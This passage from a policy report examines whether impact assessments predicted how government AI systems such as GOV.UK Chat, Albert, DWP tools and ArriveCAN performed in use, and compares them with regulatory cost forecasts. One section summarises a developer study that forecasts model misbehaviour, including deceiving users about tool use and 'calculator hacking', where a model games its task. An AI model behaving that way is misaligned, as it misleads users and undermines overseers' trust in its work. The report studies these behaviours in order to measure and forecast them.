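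The researchers do not consider cancellation a failure in itself, and they want public bodies to share what they learn from pilots. Published results would also show how often pilots prevent bad launches, which nobody can currently estimate.

### France's Albert assistant

In April 2024 France's digital directorate, DINUM, announced that it would soon provide an AI assistant called Albert to volunteer advisers at France services, a network of local offices where people get help with benefits, tax and other paperwork. Albert would give tailored answers and show its sources. Advisers could check an answer before passing it on, which made this a more cautious test than a public chatbot.

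The encouraging figures in the announcement were for a different tool. After two months, 70% of the staff using that tool felt positive about it, and 74% of the public were satisfied with the replies. A hurried reader could easily attribute these figures to Albert. DINUM's review of 2024 lists the France services version, "Albert MFS", among eight AI products it had developed, and praises the progress of ambitious projects from experiments to "concrete solutions". DINUM does not appear to have published an evaluation of how accurate Albert's answers were at the counters.

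The name Albert now refers to a different service. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) describes a shared service that lets French public bodies use a selection of AI models without each building its own system. This may well be a better use of the money, and it addresses the duplication that GDS complained about in Britain. But the success of a shared technical service is not evidence of whether the assistant helped the people at the counter.

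The French government has evaluated a later tool more openly. Between December 2025 and June 2026, DINUM provided public servants with 10,000 licences for a general assistant, and behavioural scientists at another directorate, DITP, studied how staff used it, what they thought of it and what effect it had. Their evaluation, *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), was published in the month the experiment ended. Publishing that quickly lets officials use the results when they decide on wider use, but it leaves no time to see whether staff keep using the tool.

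### Testing on people who need a correct answer

The case for learning from real use is strong, since developers can't think of all the odd ways people ask questions. Waiting also leaves people without a chatbot, and they may spend an hour on the phone or give up. A soft launch limits the damage from any fault because the fault reaches only a small share of the eventual users.

Some teams treat errors as a useful part of a pilot. The Department for Business and Trade's *Introducing Ask DBT* (2026), about a tool that helps staff find information on the department's intranet, argues that a poor answer "isn't a failure" but a way to improve the tool and its content. That is sensible for this tool, because a member of staff who gets a poor answer about booking a meeting room loses only a few minutes and works for the department that benefits from the improvements.

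A pilot's mistakes can harm members of the public who use it. One person used the comments under the GOV.UK Chat announcement to ask whether the photograph for a citizenship application should show the applicant or the referees. A wrong answer could delay the application. The developers would learn from the mistake and later users would get a better answer, but the applicant would still face the delay.

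Even in the soft launch, about 1,300 of GOV.UK Chat's answers would have fallen short of GDS's standard (15,000 × 0.88 × 0.10), if it performed as it had in the pilot and all 15,000 questions were within its remit. If everyone registered for the app used the chatbot at the same rate, the number would be about 95,000. This is a good reason to start small, provided the team uses the soft launch to find faults and act on them. The launch announcement mentions no faults found during the soft launch and no error rate at which GDS would have withdrawn the chatbot.

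People choose to use GOV.UK Chat, can see that it is a chatbot and can follow its links to the official page. Claimants whose work coach consulted A-cubed had none of these protections. *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, a blog post critical of the tool, asks whether someone who lost a benefit because of a bad answer would know that an AI was involved or could find out what it had told the work coach. A department can solve part of this problem by keeping a record of each answer with the claimant's file and telling claimants about the record.

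DWP has taken the opposite approach with Whitemail, a tool that scans claimants' letters to find vulnerable people who need help quickly. According to Toth, the tool's data protection impact assessment states that the people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement". Staff see flagged letters sooner, but a vulnerable person whose letter the tool overlooks may wait longer, and can't point out the mistake without knowing that the tool exists.

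The objection is strongest when people cannot refuse. In November 2026 the department was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, and IBTimes UK reports concerns about the stress this causes claimants. Someone who depends on the benefit can't opt out of the test, and gains nothing from being selected if the claim is correct. The department could learn much of what it needs by having the model score randomly selected claims that staff have already reviewed, without contacting claimants again. It would still need a live test to see how claimants and staff respond, but it could begin that test with a model that had already passed the test on past claims.

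## How well assessments predicted what happened

The table shows whether each documented case has a matched pair, meaning a dated assessment and a later finding about the same system. A system has two rows if it needs two separate verdicts.

| Case | Earlier document | Prediction | Result in use | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArriveCAN, Canada | Impact assessment, 2021 | Officers would correct errors, so any effect would be brief | About 10,200 people wrongly told to quarantine | Miss (failed safeguard) |
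| Copilot, Australian government | Staff survey before the trial | Less email, fewer meetings and other benefits | Agreement fell for almost every benefit | Miss (benefit) |
| Copilot, Australian Treasury | Staff survey before the trial | Only 6% expected help with a quarter of their work or less | 59% reported that little | Miss (benefit) |
| Robodebt, Australia | Legal and policy advice, 2014–15 | Averaging would be unlawful and produce wrong debts | Both proved true | Ignored warning |
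| Dutch childcare allowance | Palmen's memo, 2017 | Stopping parents' payments was unlawful | The office stopped more payments afterwards | Ignored warning |
| England's exam grades | Ofqual's tests on 2019 results | Many individual grades would be wrong | Protests, then withdrawal after four days | Ignored warning |
| MyCity chatbot, expansion in 2025 | Journalists' tests, 2024 | Wrong answers to basic questions | Failures on the new subjects too | Ignored warning |
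| GOV.UK Chat, misuse | GDS blog posts, November 2024 | Some jailbreaks might succeed | None of 508 recorded attempts did | False alarm |
| Employment Insurance model, backlog | Impact assessment, 2024 | The backlog would shrink | It reached its target | Correct |
| Copilot, Department for Work and Pensions | Theory of change, 2024 | Less time on routine tasks | 10 to 19 minutes saved a day, by users' estimates | Correct |
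| Employment Insurance model, errors | Impact assessment, 2024 | Right about 90% of "no change" claims | No published error rate | Unclear |
| Asylum summaries, UK | Evaluation of the 2024 pilot | 9% of summaries flawed | 15% to 22% failed later checks | Unclear |
| Asylum policy search, UK | Evaluation of the 2024 pilot | 37 minutes saved per case | 40% of staff felt more productive, 28% disagreed | Unclear |
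| Universal Credit advances, age | Fairness analysis, known from an auditors' description | Some bias towards older claimants | Referral 2.8 times as likely at 55–65 as at 35–44 | Unclear |
| Albert, France | Announcement, 2024 | Tailored answers with sources | No published accuracy results | Unclear |
| GOV.UK Chat, accuracy | Transparency record, 2025 | AI tools may give inaccurate responses | About 10% of answers below standard | Too vague |
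| MyCity chatbot, launch in 2023 | **None public** | – | Advice to break the law | No comparison |
| IRS chatbot, US | **None public** | – | 44 of 53 search terms failed | No comparison |
| America.gov, US | **None public** | – | Refused a question it had answered a day earlier | No comparison |
| Copilot, UK cross-government trial | **None public** | – | 26 minutes saved a day, by users' estimates | No comparison |
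| Universal Credit advances, nationality | **None public** | – | Referral 2.27 times as likely for non-UK nationals | No comparison |
| Michigan's fraud system | **None public** | – | 93% of the computer's findings wrong | No comparison |
| A-cubed and Aigent, UK | **None public** | – | Dropped after testing | No comparison |

"None public" means that outsiders don't seem to have access to any forecast, not that officials never made one.

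### What the counts show

| Class | Rows |
|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 2 |
| Ignored warning | 4 |
| Miss | 3 |
| False alarm | 1 |
| Unclear | 5 |
| Too vague to test | 1 |
| No earlier document public | 7 |

Only ten of the 23 rows allow a verdict on the earlier document. It was right in six of them, but in four of those six the people in charge went ahead anyway. Seven of the ten rows describe a failure, and someone had foreseen four of those failures. Four of the five specific warnings came true.

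These percentages depend on a few debatable decisions. If the Home Office said it would never have launched its summarising tool with a 15% error rate, that row would become a miss, and the share of failures foreseen would fall to 50%. But two of the three misses come from surveys of what staff hoped Copilot would do for them, which are weak assessments. Excluding those two would raise the share to 80%.

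None of the four correct warnings came from a standard assessment form. The Robodebt warning came from lawyers and a policy adviser, the Dutch allowances warning from a lawyer, the MyCity warning from journalists, and the exam grades warning from statisticians' tests. Each came from examining how one particular system worked or what it produced. Only one standard form in the table, the ArriveCAN assessment, contained a checkable prediction about harm, and that prediction was wrong. This comparison may underrate the forms, because UK departments have withheld or redacted many of theirs, and some of the hidden pages may contain good warnings.

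The counts do not represent government systems in general. The Robodebt and Dutch memos are public because investigators looked for documents that had proved right, and nobody publishes memos that predicted a disaster that never came. The count of one false alarm is therefore certainly too low, and the 80% figure overstates how accurate warnings are. Systems that work without trouble are also largely missing. A full register of failures would not solve the problem by itself, because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds that the organisations recording AI incidents define, classify and report them inconsistently, which makes incidents hard to compare.

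### Environmental and regulatory forecasts

A fairer test takes a set of forecasts and checks what happened, whether or not anything went wrong. Wood and colleagues did this for British planning projects by visiting the sites, interviewing people and reading the files. They found that 79% of the predictions they could check were accurate or nearly so, compared with six of ten predictions in the table above. The gap doesn't prove that AI assessors are worse forecasters, because the table contains so many scandals. But their job is probably harder, since a chatbot changes more from month to month than a finished building does.

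Economists have similarly checked agencies' forecasts of what government rules would cost. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared forecasts for environmental and workplace safety rules with later studies of the same rules, mostly by independent researchers. They asked more than 50 experts for suitable cases and found 25. Several experts were sure that evidence existed for a particular rule, but the economists could not find it. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own margin of error or within 25% of its estimate.

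The expanded journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for three. One reason was unforeseen technology. For example, car makers replaced a banned refrigerant with a substance that had no commercial production method when the US Environmental Protection Agency first estimated the cost.

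Some rules also cost less than forecast because they achieved less than planned. Firms spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not comply with it. Likewise, if an AI tool costs a department half the forecast, the department should check whether many staff have stopped using it.

Harrington and colleagues also show that the same forecast can be judged accurate, too high or too low, depending on the measure. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on cutting pollution. Instead, 200 plants spend $100,000 each, and they had been polluting only half as much as the agency thought. The forecast of total cost, $20 million, was right. The forecast of cost per plant was twice the true figure, while the cost of removing each unit of pollution was 50% higher than expected. A chatbot's accuracy and its answer rate can also lead to different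 verdicts, so assessors have to choose the measure before launch.

A fixed margin like the 25% in the cost study would also settle some of the unclear rows. A 25% margin around the asylum pilot's 9% extends to about 11%, and both later rates fall outside it. The pilot would then count as a miss, provided specialists had applied the same standard both times. An analyst who picks the margin after seeing the results can choose one that produces either verdict.

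### Why benefits tend to disappoint

Agencies overestimate the cost of regulation, yet governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of railways and weapons. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in who objects. Companies complain loudly if a rule costs more than the agency said, but the agency and contractor behind a public project both want it to go ahead, so neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. They cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, which found that local officials grossly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated building costs.

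Buying an AI tool is more like building a railway than writing a rule, because the department wants the project, the supplier wants the contract, and the people who might lose from it often don't know it exists. This suggests that officials' forecasts will tend to exaggerate benefits. The two Copilot surveys in Australia are consistent with this, though they recorded the hopes of users, who weren't trying to sell the tool.

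Forecasts can be too optimistic even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten tools would each save staff ten minutes a day, and careful analysts produce estimates from five to 15 minutes. A department that buys the three tools with the highest estimates might expect 14 minutes from each and get ten, because it selected the estimates that happened to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. A department can allow for it by lowering its estimates for the chosen tools before it promises savings to the finance ministry.

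### How AI developers' forecasts have fared

The best recent test of AI forecasts comes from a developer, not a government. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove anything that identifies the user.
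2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model count how many replies show each kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it has used.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The researchers finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also looked back at three earlier releases.

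Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new forecasting method correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, cover only some of these categories. In those categories, the new method was right 92% of the time, while the usual tests were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

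The forecasts of GPT-5.4's exact rates did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The new method was closer to the truth in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, but in only three of the nine where it hadn't. Few government assessments include such a comparison, but they should, because a department's forecast for a new version of its chatbot adds nothing if it is no more accurate than last year's results.

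OpenAI badly underestimated one behavior, "calculator hacking", in which the model games its training instead of doing the task properly. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause appears to be that the simulation did not reproduce the tools the model has in real use. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

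Government pilots can easily be too small to reveal behavior this rare. GOV.UK Chat's web pilot included 23,838 questions. A pilot of that size would probably contain no cases of calculator hacking at the rate OpenAI predicted, and about eight at the real rate.

The method would suit a public chatbot well. The Government Digital Service could put the questions from its pilots to each new model, publish the expected error rate, and compare it with the actual rate a month after switching to that model. Outsiders could try something similar, since Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful forecasts from a public collection of chatbot conversations.

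Other research compares kinds of risk and not individual systems. Rao and colleagues set the risks that developers and researchers write about beside the harms in a database of AI incidents:

| Kind of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' list | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
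| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions but 27% of incidents. Each column adds up to 100% across all categories, so if fraudsters cause more incidents, every other harm's share shrinks even if that harm is just as common as before. The gap therefore doesn't show that developers worry too much about bias. The incidents also come from news reports, which seldom cover an official who trusts a bad summary, so the 2% for overreliance may understate how often it happens.

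These results agree with the broader literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and that testing before release cannot catch every failure.

### The argument for giving up on assessments

With a record like this, a busy official might reasonably ask why anyone should go on writing assessments. The argument has three premises:

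1. Assessments have mostly failed to predict what happened.
2. If assessors name a harm that never occurs, their prediction was wrong.
3. An assessment that predicts badly has no other use.

If all three are true, the staff who write assessments should do something else, such as watching systems more closely after launch.

### Whether assessments have mostly failed

The table doesn't support the claim that assessments failed to predict what happened. Thirteen of the 23 rows allow no verdict, and in the other ten, the earlier document was right more often than wrong. A vague assessment doesn't count as a failed prediction either. ThePrint reports that New York City put a notice on its chatbot's website saying responses "may sometimes be inaccurate or incomplete". That would have been true whether the chatbot got one answer in a million wrong or half of them.

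This objection justifies the practice of assessment but not the vague documents. Critics are right that those documents are a waste of time, at least for prediction.

Officials also have a reason to stay vague when numerical forecasts are optional, because making an honest forecast is riskier than making none. A team that forecasts 5% errors and gets 10% looks less competent than one that forecast nothing and got 20%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some risk management standards call only for continued monitoring, while others stress comparing predicted with actual outcomes. If a government applied the stricter kind to every department, officials would lose most of the advantage of not making forecasts.

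### Harms that an assessment prevented

Assessors can also be right about a harm that never occurs, because people may act on the warning and prevent it. Harrington and colleagues mention an American limit on a toxic chemical in cattle. Officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals to comply, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows. The estimate was far too high as a forecast, but it may have been quite accurate about what would have happened without those precautions.

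GOV.UK Chat is a similar case. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that the team began explaining hallucination during sign-up after early tests showed that some users trusted the answers too much. If every later user had checked the answers carefully, someone comparing documents would have marked the concern about overtrust as a false alarm.

This excuse could be made for any predicted harm that doesn't appear, even one that was never a real risk, so assessors need some evidence that the danger was real and that their safeguard stopped it. The recorded jailbreaking attempts show that people did attack the chatbot, so the Government Digital Service's warning was useful even though it counts as a false alarm. A team can collect this kind of evidence for other risks by logging what its safeguards block, such as questions containing personal data.

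Some assessors also deliberately estimate the upper limit of a harm. Harrington and colleagues note that several American environmental laws encourage agencies to estimate the highest possible cost, and they suggest publishing a best estimate next to it. Privacy assessors who describe the worst case could do the same, so that readers know which figure to compare with the results.

Prevention explains why a predicted harm did not occur, but not why an unpredicted one did. The number of people who did not have to quarantine is therefore no defence of the ArriveCAN assessment.

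### Uses other than prediction

Many supporters of assessments have valued them mainly for purposes other than prediction. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), an AI Now Institute proposal that helped shape the debate, lists four aims. Only one, building an agency's own ability to anticipate problems, is about prediction. The others are to tell the public which systems affect them, let outside researchers examine those systems, and let people dispute their use.

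Under the proposal, an agency would publish its assessment before buying a system, invite comments, and give people a formal way to challenge an inadequate assessment. The timing matters because it is easier to oppose a system before the agency has signed a contract. The proposal is modeled on American environmental law, which requires an impact statement for major federal projects. Reisman and colleagues concede that these statements have not solved environmental problems, but many observers credit them with making officials take the environment more seriously.

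ArriveCAN shows that even a wrong prediction can be useful in this way. Because the Public Health Agency had put its reassurance in writing, the privacy commissioner could quote it and show that it was false. Without the document, the agencies could have described their expectations however they liked. The border agency eventually corrected the false records, which suggests that the commissioner's report also had some effect.

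Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment produces accountability only if it goes to a body that can demand changes or give people a remedy. In some fields, the organisation being assessed also judges the results. A company that commissions a study of its own effects on human rights, for example, decides which findings to act on. Defenders of that arrangement reply that the public can still boycott the company, but claimants can't boycott the only office that pays unemployment benefit.

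New York's auditors were independent, but they could not force anyone to act. According to a summary of the audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's technology office disagreed with every recommendation and chose to change nothing. The chatbot stayed open until a new mayor closed it.

Outside review may also improve the forecasts themselves, though the evidence is slight. In 1981 the White House expanded its oversight of new federal rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of all five earlier rules that Harrington and colleagues examined. Of the 13 later rules, agencies overestimated the cost of five, underestimated two and got four right, with no verdict on the other two. With so few rules, the improvement could be luck, and estimates of cost per unit of pollution did not become more accurate.

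An assessment that predicts badly can still be worth making, but only if other people can read it and somebody can act on it. Reisman and colleagues criticise data protection impact assessments because organisations need not publish them and the law provides no outside review by researchers. The equality assessment of the Universal Credit model is unpublished, so claimants cannot dispute it. Even publication may not be enough. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of 480 AI incidents since 2020, says it is still unclear whether the existing ways of holding organisations responsible work once a system has done harm.

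An inaccurate assessment can also do harm if people believe it. The reassurance about ArriveCAN helped keep its risk rating down, and a higher rating would have required stricter checks. Testers could have checked that reassurance in an afternoon by entering a wrong quarantine status in a dummy traveller's file, having an officer let the traveller through, and seeing what the app did next.
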